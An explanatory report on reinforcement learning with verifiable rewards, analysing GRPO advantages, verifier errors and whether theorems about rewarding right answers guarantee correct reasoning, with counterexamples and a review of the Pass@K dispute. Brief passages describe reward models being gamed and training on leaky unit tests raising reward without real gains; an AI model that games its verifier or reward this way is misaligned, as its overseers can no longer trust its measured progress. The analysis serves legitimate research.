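# How much conditional training guarantees tell us about whether AI learns intended behaviour

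## How language models are trained by reward, and what a conditional theorem says

A language model is a program that, given a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called the policy. During training, the model produces responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, such as comparing it with an answer key or running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on refining a model after its initial training on text, introduced the term. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. The score of DeepSeek's first such model, R1-Zero, on a 2024 mathematics competition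 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Several researchers have proved that, under stated assumptions, RLVR moves a model towards right answers, or even towards right reasoning. The assumptions usually include some form of the tracking premise, which is that the reward already favours correct behaviour over incorrect behaviour. What we can conclude about a real model from such a theorem therefore depends on whether the premise holds for that model and how closely "right answers" match what the designers wanted.

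### One training step

Suppose a language model must find the probability that two fair dice have an odd sum, and the answer key lists "1/2". The training procedure in this example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

In this example, the model first samples eight responses to the same question. (R1-Zero sampled 16 per question, with 32 questions per step.) Each response has a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, followed by a final answer in a fixed place where a program can find it. Suppose two responses end in "1/2", five in "5/11", and one in "0.5". The reasoning behind "5/11" is that five of the eleven possible sums are odd, and it treats all eleven as equally likely.

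The verifier, the program that scores responses, compares each final answer with the key. This verifier is crude and compares only strings of characters, so it gives a reward of 1 to the two responses that end in "1/2" and 0 to the other six.

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward measured against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of all $G$ responses in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. The mean in the dice example is 2/8, or 0.25. Two responses lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the squared deviations add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each rewarded response gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.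 (Code that divides by seven instead of eight, as statisticians do for samples, gets +1.62 and −0.54. The size of an advantage depends on that convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, but its sign does not: positive means above the group's mean.)

If all eight responses earn the same reward, none is above or below the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the step. Rare successes count for more. When a fraction $p$ of the group earns the reward, each rewarded response has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is +2.65 for one success in eight and only +0.38 for seven in eight. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses earn the same reward. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this gives less weight to hard questions with only a few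 successes, which may be the very ones worth learning from.

The last part of the step is the update. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write it in a simplified form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y_i$ to question $q$. Each gradient term is the direction in parameter space that would raise the probability of one response fastest. The advantage determines whether the algorithm moves forward or backward along that direction, and how far. So the two "1/2" responses become more probable and the other six become less probable. The full algorithm also caps how much any one response can shift the policy in an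 update, and penalizes drift from the reference policy, which is the model before the training in question. (DeepSeek loosened this penalty for R1-Zero by replacing the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.) The algorithm then repeats the process with fresh samples. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every word of a response receives the same advantage. If a response makes a mistake in its third line, then makes a second mistake that cancels the first, and ends in the correct answer, "1/2", training reinforces every line, including the two mistakes.

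### True reward and proxy reward

The response that ended in "0.5" was right, but it had the same advantage, −0.58, as the five that ended in "5/11", so the update made it less probable. The true reward is the score a response would get from a judge who applied the designers' standard. The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and only this score enters the formula for the advantage. A right response that goes unrewarded, like the one that ended in "0.5", is a false negative, and a wrong response that is rewarded is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a real checker that produces false positives by accepting answers that are off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger.

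A better verifier would have rewarded three responses in the dice example, giving each an advantage of +1.29 and each "5/11" response an advantage of −0.77. The false negative therefore changed the advantage of every response in the group, not just the correct one that was denied a reward, because the algorithm scores each response relative to its group.

Whether a rewarded response is a false positive depends on what the designers want. Suppose one of the two rewarded responses argued that a sum is either odd or even, so the chance is one half. The answer is right, but the argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would give a double six a chance of one half when its chance is 1/36. The verifier made no error if the true reward is correctness of the final answer, but the response is a false positive if the designers wanted valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note of such cases in general.

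Writers on RLVR often don't distinguish the two rewards. DeepSeek sensibly preferred rule-based checks on reasoning tasks because it had found that neural reward models, networks trained to predict how good a response is, could be gamed in large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and credits RLVR with an "absence of reward model error", except for solutions that pass the check without being correct. That exception is broad, because it includes every false positive. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, says more carefully that training moves a model towards solutions that pass the verifiers.

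A theorem can treat reward and correctness as the same thing, provided it states this as a premise. Wen and colleagues, who derive an increase in correct reasoning from rewards on answers alone, define the reward as the correctness of the answer. They therefore assume a verifier that makes no errors, and whether a given verifier meets that assumption is a separate question.

### What a proof settles

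A conditional theorem has the form "if the premises hold, the conclusion holds". A valid proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but does not by itself establish that the premises or the conclusion are true. If a premise is false, the theorem gives no information about the conclusion, which may still be true for another reason. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. For example, if a theorem's premises imply that correct reasoning becomes more frequent, and measurements of a training run show it becoming rarer, then at least one premise failed in that run.

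Complexity theory, the study of how much computing time problems require, recently provided a very clear example of a premise failing. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Researchers could not prove ETH, but they proved many results that assume it. For example, one can search a network of $n$ points for $k$ points that are all connected to one another by trying every set of $k$, in time about $n^k$. If ETH is true, no algorithm is fundamentally faster.

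In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Theorems of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard" are still theorems, but they are no longer a reason to believe that the problem is hard. They are not a reason to believe that it is easy either, because the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. For example, a much faster search for connected groups may or may not exist.

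Some of the old proofs now have a new use. Many conditional results rest on a reduction, a method for turning one problem into another, and the reductions still work. A faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, appeared the same month. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), counts some 15 to 20 problems that earlier proofs had linked to 3SUM by reductions in both directions. Theorists used to read those proofs as evidence that all of the problems were hard, but combined with the new algorithm they yield faster algorithms for all of them.

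This was not due to carelessness. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow listed a stronger version of ETH alongside the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of either, though he did not expect a disproof soon. Ten years later, the stronger version of ETH turned out to be false and the Unique Games Conjecture true. Checking the proofs that relied on them would not have shown which was true.

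A theorem with a false premise can still be useful for some purposes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, so little has changed for practical computing. The question of when a false premise is harmless in this way is about idealization.

Unlike ETH, which is a single mathematical statement that is either true or false, the premises of a training theorem depend on the particular model, verifier and set of questions. They have to be checked by measurement because they can hold in one run and fail in the next. They can also hold early in a run and fail later, because the verifier's errors change as the policy produces different responses, as Gupta and Joshi found across the studies they reviewed.

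### Five claims about a trained model

What there is to measure depends on the claim. People who say that training "worked" may mean any of these, in order of growing strength:

1. The model earns more reward.
2. It gives more right answers.
3. Its written reasoning is more often correct.
4. That reasoning produces the answer.
5. The model does what its designers intended outside training too.

Each step up needs support of its own, because a claim on this list can be true while the one after it is false.

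The claim that the model earns more reward is closest to what the algorithm itself delivers. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference policy. They observe that the analysis holds for any reward that is either 0 or 1. It would hold even for a verifier that rewarded wrong answers, or responses containing the word "certainly". Concluding that the model gives more right answers therefore requires evidence about the verifier. In one study in their survey, which trained a model against leaky unit tests, training reward rose by 8.37 but the score on held-out problems rose by only 0.20.

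A model can give more right answers without reasoning better, as the "either odd or even" response illustrates. Wen and colleagues report that models before RLVR often reach correct answers through inaccurate or incomplete chains of thought. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero placed no constraint on the reasoning, apart from a component for correct formatting. Showing that reasoning improved requires grading the reasoning as well as the answers.

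Reasoning that passes a grader's check may still not have produced the answer. If the dice question appeared many times in a model's training text, the model may have "1/2" ready before it writes a word, and still write a flawless argument about odd and even numbers. The quality of that argument would be a poor guide to what the model will do on an unfamiliar question, where it has no answer ready. Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer requires intervening, for instance by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, because even a careful reading can't show this.

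Intended behaviour outside training is even harder to guarantee, because designers want many things that no answer checker scores. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.3 to 87.6 and its average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8, but its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These differences are small, come from a single final run, and may not mean much. But in the experiments leading up to that run, models that drifted further from the starting model typically ended with lower average scores across the benchmarks. R1-Zero had clearer side effects. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered the model's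 performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

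## The theorem that rewarding right answers makes reasoning correct

Checking a model's final answer is much easier than grading its reasoning, which is slow and unreliable, so it would be convenient if rewarding right answers were enough to make the reasoning correct too. Wen and colleagues set out to prove this in June 2025. The conclusion of their Theorem 1 is that GRPO makes correct chains of thought steadily more frequent.

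### The premises

The theorem deals with one question at a time. A chain of thought counts as correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Three probabilities describe the model on that question:

- $p_c$ is the probability that the chain is correct.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that a response with a correct chain ends in the right answer.
- $\beta$ is the probability that a response with an incorrect chain ends in the right answer.

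The main premise is that $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues call this "logical coherence" in the June 2025 text and the "Logic Prior" in the version that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They base it on the belief that models learn a good deal of knowledge and logic from their initial training on text. They also assume that the group of sampled responses is large enough to give a stable mean and standard deviation, and that the rewards within it are not all equal.

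### The proof

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a response with a correct chain has expected reward $\alpha$ and a response with an incorrect chain has expected reward $\beta$. The average over all responses is

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta$$

In a large group the mean reward is close to $\mu$, and the standard deviation is close to $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. (The paper has a longer, three-term formula for $\sigma^2$, which reduces to this one because the reward is always 0 or 1.) The expected advantages are therefore:

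$$E[A \mid \text{correct chain}] = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

$$E[A \mid \text{incorrect chain}] = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

As long as the model produces some chains of each kind, the signs depend only on whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

Suppose 30% of the chains are correct, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The mean reward is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$ and the standard deviation is about 0.485. Responses with correct chains then have an average advantage of about +0.87, and those with incorrect chains about −0.37.

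With the same 30% but $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.470. The signs reverse, to about −0.15 for correct chains and +0.06 for incorrect ones. This could happen on a question whose answer is easy to guess but whose proper solution is so long that the model often runs out of space or makes a mistake when writing down the result.

The assumption of a large group matters less than it seems to. Let $a_+$ be the average advantage of a right answer and $a_-$ that of a wrong one, in groups of any fixed size. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so $\mu a_+ + (1-\mu)a_- = 0$, and therefore

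$$E[A \mid \text{correct chain}] = \alpha a_+ + (1-\alpha)a_- = (\alpha-\mu)(a_+ - a_-)$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$, even in groups of 16 like those of R1-Zero. Only the exact sizes require a large group.

This part of the proof is sound, but it nearly restates its premise, because the expected advantage of correct chains is positive if and only if $\alpha > \beta$. The algebra also doesn't depend on what "correct" means. Any other trait that a chain either has or lacks could take its place, and chains with that trait would have a positive expected advantage if they reached the right answer more often than chains without it. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "correct" with "long", assume that long chains reach the right answer more often than short ones, and offer this as the reason that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training.

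### From positive advantages to more correct reasoning

In the last step of the proof, Wen and colleagues argue that the update makes responses with positive advantage more likely and responses with negative advantage less likely, and that $p_c$ therefore "increases monotonically". This doesn't follow, because a class of responses can have a positive average advantage while its most common member has a large negative one. The update can then lower the total probability of the class.

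The following counterexample is new to this report. It uses the simplest kind of policy, a fixed list of possible responses with one adjustable number, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives the gradient step for this kind of policy. Each logit changes by the step size, times the probability of the response, times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. GRPO's expected step has the same form, with that amount divided by $\sigma$. The step includes the probability because the algorithm samples common responses more often.

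Suppose the model has these 541 responses to a question:

| Number of responses | Reasoning | Answer | Probability of each | Total probability | Change in each logit, per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.221 |
| 40 | correct | right | 0.0075 | 0.30 | +0.0068 |
| 250 | incorrect | right | 0.001 | 0.25 | +0.0009 |
| 250 | incorrect | wrong | 0.001 | 0.25 | −0.0011 |

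Half of the probability is on correct reasoning. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability 0.3 out of 0.5, so $\alpha = 0.6$, and incorrect reasoning reaches it half the time, so $\beta = 0.5$. The premise holds, and the expected advantages are about +0.10 for correct reasoning and −0.10 for incorrect reasoning, as the theorem requires. But an expected gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the share of correct reasoning from 50% to about 49.8%. The share of right answers rises from 55% to about 55.3%, so training is going well as measured by the reward.

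The cause is the one common response that has correct reasoning but a wrong answer. Its logit falls more than thirty times as fast as any other logit changes. The probability it loses spreads over the other responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so 5/8 of it goes to responses with incorrect reasoning.

In this example the fall is temporary. Once that response has become rare, nearly all the remaining correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and its share starts to climb. But a variant makes the fall permanent. In this variant, 300 responses with correct reasoning have probability 0.001 each and all reach the right answer. One response with flawed reasoning has probability 0.2 and also reaches the right answer, while 500 other flawed responses, with probability 0.001 each, reach wrong answers. Then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta \approx 0.29$, which is about as favourable as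 one could hope for. However, the logit of the common flawed response rises 200 times as fast as that of any correct one, and the share of correct reasoning falls from the first step onwards.

### What would close the gap

The theorem needs a further premise about how the update turns advantages into probabilities. One that works is the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. Under this equation the probability of each response grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its advantage, however common the response is. Adding up over all correct chains gives

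$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = \frac{p_c(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$. Hennes and colleagues show that the ordinary softmax gradient differs from the replicator equation by exactly the extra factor of probability that drives the counterexample. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same extra factor, and notes that natural gradient ascent removes it. (Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the parameters do.)

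It also suffices to keep the ordinary gradient and assume that, among correct chains and also among incorrect ones, there is no correlation between how common a response is and whether it reaches the right answer. Both examples above violate this assumption, because in each one a very common response differs from most others of its kind in whether it reaches the right answer.

The repaired theorem is still weaker than it looks. GRPO gives all right answers to a question the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor under the replicator equation, and the proportion of them reached by correct reasoning never changes. With 30% correct chains, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, 24% of responses initially have correct reasoning and a right answer, and 14% have incorrect reasoning and a right answer. As wrong answers disappear, the share of responses with correct reasoning rises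 from 30% towards a limit of $0.24/0.38 \approx 63\%$.

Wen and colleagues suggest that during training $\alpha$ will rise and $\beta$ will fall, which would widen the gap and speed up progress. But on a single question the update pushes $\beta$ up as well, because it rewards incorrect chains that reach the right answer and penalizes those that don't. If $\beta$ falls, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out, most plausibly that a network uses the same parameters for all questions. A sound method earns reward on many questions and a lucky shortcut on only a few, so training might favour the sound method in the long run. Wen and colleagues hint at this when they attribute the rise in $\alpha$ to sounder reasoning "across various question prompts". This may well be true, but the theorem can't establish it because it treats each question separately.

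Shared parameters also mean that raising the probability of one response can lower that of another. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that under GRPO the probability of a right response often rises only marginally, and sometimes falls. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO training almost never raised the probabilities of the least probable right responses. The extra factor of probability in the softmax gradient would produce a similar pattern, although He and colleagues attribute it more loosely to biases of the optimizer. A positive advantage therefore does not guarantee that a response becomes more probable in a real network.

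### The dispute over Pass@K

Wen and colleagues wrote the theorem as part of a reply to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR using Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled responses is right. The trained models did better with one sample, but the reference models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples, on every benchmark and in every model family they tried. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter reference model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at $K = 128$. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, the one-sample score on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while Pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already find, but leaves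 it able to solve fewer problems overall.

Wen and colleagues reproduced the crossing curves but explained them differently. They argue that, with enough attempts, the reference model gets credit for lucky guesses. This is a reasonable worry about AIME, an American mathematics competition, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the experiments allowed up to 1,024 attempts. In one AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the reference model wrote that the rhombus must be a square, misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, and still got the right answer, 480.

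They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if the answer is right and the chain is correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet both conditions, the estimate for a question is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the probability that $K$ responses drawn from the $G$ include none of the $D$ good ones. Replacing $D$ with $C$, the number of responses with right answers, gives ordinary Pass@K.

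Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, the reference model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The results varied a lot by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Largest $K$ | Difference in CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | Trained model ahead at every $K$ |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | Trained model ahead at every $K$, by a wider margin |
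| AMC23 | 1,024 | Small, as the reference model catches up |
| Math-500 | 128 | Small, as the reference model catches up |
| Minerva | 128 | No improvement from training |

AIME 2025 is the best evidence of the five because its problems came out after the reference model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized them. Wen and colleagues suggest that Math-500 and AMC23 are too easy, or were already in the training data. They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between Minerva, which has many physics problems with free-form answers, and DAPO's training problems, which all had integer answers. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. On AIME, RLVR on mathematics produced no distinct gap at large $K$, even with the new metric, when it started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

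Lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues checked for them by reading the chains of thought for the hardest questions that each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reference model had at least one correct chain on 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case for the reference model. These samples are tiny, particularly for AIME, but they give no sign that the reference model relied more on luck.

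Formal proofs offer a cleaner test because a program can check every step, so a lucky guess with a bad argument earns no reward. He and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in the language Lean. Compared with the reference model, the trained model had better Pass@K for $K$ up to about 16 but worse Pass@K at large $K$. The run was short, with a single pass over 9,600 theorems, but it shows that the curves can cross even when guessing plays no part. Pass@K at large $K$ improved substantially when He and colleagues changed the reward to favour rare proofs or took more gradient steps on each batch. The crossover therefore seems to depend on the training recipe and is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

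Results conflict in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is also very unlikely. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested other models and found that the trained model stayed ahead on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, for $K$ up to 1,024. On one version that they examined more closely, the models differed at large $K$ only on the medium and hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists evidence on both sides and identifies confounders including contaminated data, benchmark design and the quality of the reference model.

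### The model that judged the reasoning

The results on AIME depend on how the chains are checked for correctness. Wen and colleagues had too many to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They prompted it to go through each solution step by step, classify any errors, and finish with yes or no. They ran it three times on each chain and reported results under three rules, which counted a chain as correct if at least one run, a majority, or all three ended in yes.

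They point out that requiring three acceptances cuts the judge's probability of wrongly accepting a chain from $p$ to $p^3$. This assumes the three verdicts are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same text with the same prompt. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of mistake, it will miss that mistake all three times.

Wen and colleagues also inspected some verdicts by hand, concentrating on questions where a few answers were right but the judge had rejected every chain, and they agreed with the rejections. This is useful evidence that the judge wasn't unfair to the reference model, but the trained model's high score depends on acceptances, which this check didn't test.

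Acceptances are the weak point. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the judges by inserting known errors into the reasoning or final answers of solutions, while keeping the original prompt and the three verdicts. The judges did not reliably detect errors in the steps. Their verdicts depended mostly on whether the chain agreed with the final answer, and the judge that Wen and colleagues had used also accepted most solutions with wrong answers. If a judge accepts nearly everything, CoT-Pass@K is almost the same as Pass@K wherever answers are mostly right. The average difference between the two metrics fell from 19.7 points for one generation of models to 4.1 for the next.

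None of this means the gap on AIME isn't real. The rhombus argument is wrong, and a judge that accepts too much would not by itself create a gap between two models. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and so is the amount of flawed reasoning that remains in the trained model, though it is probably more than the judge detected.

In one experiment that relies less on the judge, Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the reference model to imitate chains from different stages of training. Copies that learned from later chains did better on AIME, and those that learned from the final model's chains matched that model's one-sample score, so the chains did improve in some respect. However, later chains were also better training material when the judge had found errors in them. The experiment therefore measures how useful a chain is to learn from rather than whether it is correct.

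### Flawed reasoning during training

To see when reasoning improves, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training from the start. The training took more than two weeks on 32 graphics processors, and the model scored about 44% on AIME 2024 with one sample, below the 50% or more in the original report. For each training question, they tracked the fraction of answers that were right, $C/G$, and the fraction of right answers whose chain of thought the judge accepted, $D/C$.

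Gains on AIME 2024 appeared within the first 20 steps, and the mean of $D/C$ rose slowly throughout training on both easy and hard questions. After 400 steps the model answered most of the fully learned questions correctly almost every time, but the median $D/C$ on them was only about 0.7. This means that on a typical fully learned question, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about three in ten right answers. Further training could do little to change this, because few groups of answers to these questions still had mixed rewards.

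If 99% of the answers to a question are right and 30% of those right answers come from flawed chains, then at least about 97% of the flawed chains must end in a right answer. Assuming the judge was right to reject these chains, $\beta$ had risen almost to 1 on these questions instead of falling, as the calculation for a single question predicts, and the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ had nearly closed.

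Other papers also find that some right answers still rest on flawed reasoning after training, but they differ on how this changes as training proceeds. *FAPO* (2025) finds flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of right answers across several models, and reports that it becomes much less common during training but never disappears. Using a larger model to detect the flawed reasoning and penalizing it slowed improvement at first but led to better final performance. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions that models fail to learn, the quality of reasoning behind right answers does not improve effectively. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a training run on tasks with images in which accuracy rose from 51% to 54% while the reasoning became less reliable.

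*Steepest Paths First* (2026) made one of the more careful measurements, calibrating a stronger judge on 150 right answers per condition and cross-checking it against a second judge. On 50 hard problems, the chance that a single response was right rose from 11.36% at step 40 to 13.79% at step 100, but the chance that it was right and had valid reasoning rose only from 9.01% to 9.57%. These figures imply that the share of right answers with valid reasoning fell from about 79% to about 69%. The number of problems the model could solve with valid reasoning in 192 attempts fell only from 27 to 26.

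### Do the experiments test the theorem?

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues wrote that their training results "strongly validate" the theory. In the published version, they wrote a little more modestly that the training dynamics "align pretty well" with it. But the experiments do not test the premise. Measuring $\alpha$ requires counting how often correct chains end in wrong answers, and measuring $\beta$ requires counting all the incorrect chains, including those that end in wrong answers. Wen and colleagues report only $C$ and $D$, which leave out the reasoning behind wrong answers. The late-training figures constrain $\beta$ only because hardly any wrong answers were left by then, and those figures count against the expectation that $\beta$ falls.

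The experiments come closer to testing the conclusion, but they measure $D/C$, the share of correct chains among right answers, whereas the theorem is about $p_c$, their share among all responses. Under the replicator equation, $p_c$ rises while $D/C$ stays fixed. A steady rise in $D/C$ is a good sign for the run, but the theorem's mechanism doesn't explain it without some extra effect, such as shared parameters.

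Even a direct measurement of rising $p_c$ would not confirm that $\alpha > \beta$ was the cause. The survey mentioned above lists among the sceptics' evidence the finding that spurious rewards also improve Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen2.5-32B was the reference model here. A model that improves under a reward unrelated to correctness is not improving for the reason the theorem gives.

The theorem has even less bearing on the benchmark results, because it covers only the questions used in training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives "no guarantee" of generalization, and in the June text they argue that the lack of improvement on Minerva therefore doesn't count against their theory. That is correct, but by the same reasoning the improvement on AIME doesn't count in its favour.

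Wen and colleagues say that the premise of logical coherence "may not always hold", because a model can retain biases from its initial training that happen to lead to right answers. Training could then reinforce incorrect chains of reasoning. As possible remedies, they suggest human feedback or guidance from responses that the model did not produce itself. In the published version, they also say they suspect that such reinforced chains caused R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing.

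This describes the danger too narrowly, because GRPO reinforces incorrect chains that reach the right answer, whether or not $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ easily satisfy the premise, but one in five incorrect chains still reaches the right answer, and GRPO gives it an advantage of about +1.28, the same as it gives a correct chain with the right answer.

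## What it means for a reward to track correctness

Wen and colleagues assumed an error-free verifier and asked whether rewarding right answers improves reasoning. Other theorems concern how the reward a model receives relates to the true reward. Some assume that the two are equal, while others assume only that they are correlated, or that very large errors are rare enough. A weaker assumption holds for more training runs but supports a weaker conclusion.

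### When the reward equals correctness

The simplest assumption is that the verifier rewards a response if and only if it is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) treats the reward as a check of correctness and proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference policy's.

The proof follows the model on one question through repeated rounds of training. In each round, training finds the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. (To get the KL divergence, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes each response, and average it over the new policy's responses.) The solution reweights the reference policy:

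$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, the advantages of a rewarded and an unrewarded response differ by $1/\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}$, where $p_{n-1}$ is the success probability in the previous round. The odds of success in round $n$ are therefore

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

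The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so $p_n$ is greater than $p_{\text{ref}}$ whenever $p_{\text{ref}}$ is neither 0 nor 1.

Suppose $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, a much stronger penalty than the 0.1 in Mroueh's experiment. The success probability rises from 20% to 75% in the first round, then falls to 72% and 70%, and settles at about 68%. So it is higher than the reference policy's after every round, but it can fall from one round to the next.

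The proof does not depend on what the reward measures, as Gupta and Joshi observed of such analyses. "Success" means only that the verifier accepts the response, and Mroueh's list of verifiable rewards includes checks of formatting.

If the verifier makes errors, success and correctness can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 40% of the reference policy's responses are right, but the verifier accepts only a tenth of these, or 4% of all responses. It also accepts wrong responses that make up another 16%, so $p_{\text{ref}}$ is again 0.2. Training multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. When the accepted share reaches 68%, right answers have fallen from 40% of responses to 28%. The theorem still holds for this run because the verifier's acceptance rate more than tripled.

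This example is extreme. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) extends the recursion to verifiers that err at random. It shows that correctness still ends above its starting level if the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one, but lower than it would with a perfect verifier.

The theorem also idealizes the training. It leaves out GRPO's cap on how much an update can shift the policy and assumes that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible policies. Mroueh shows that small departures from the optimum do limited harm if their total stays small. He also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Almost any working method would produce a rise, so this is weak evidence for the theory. A more specific prediction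 is that a question with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0$ should not improve, because reweighting cannot create a response that the reference policy never gives. Consistent with this, the success rate on such questions barely changed.

### When the true reward generates people's preferences

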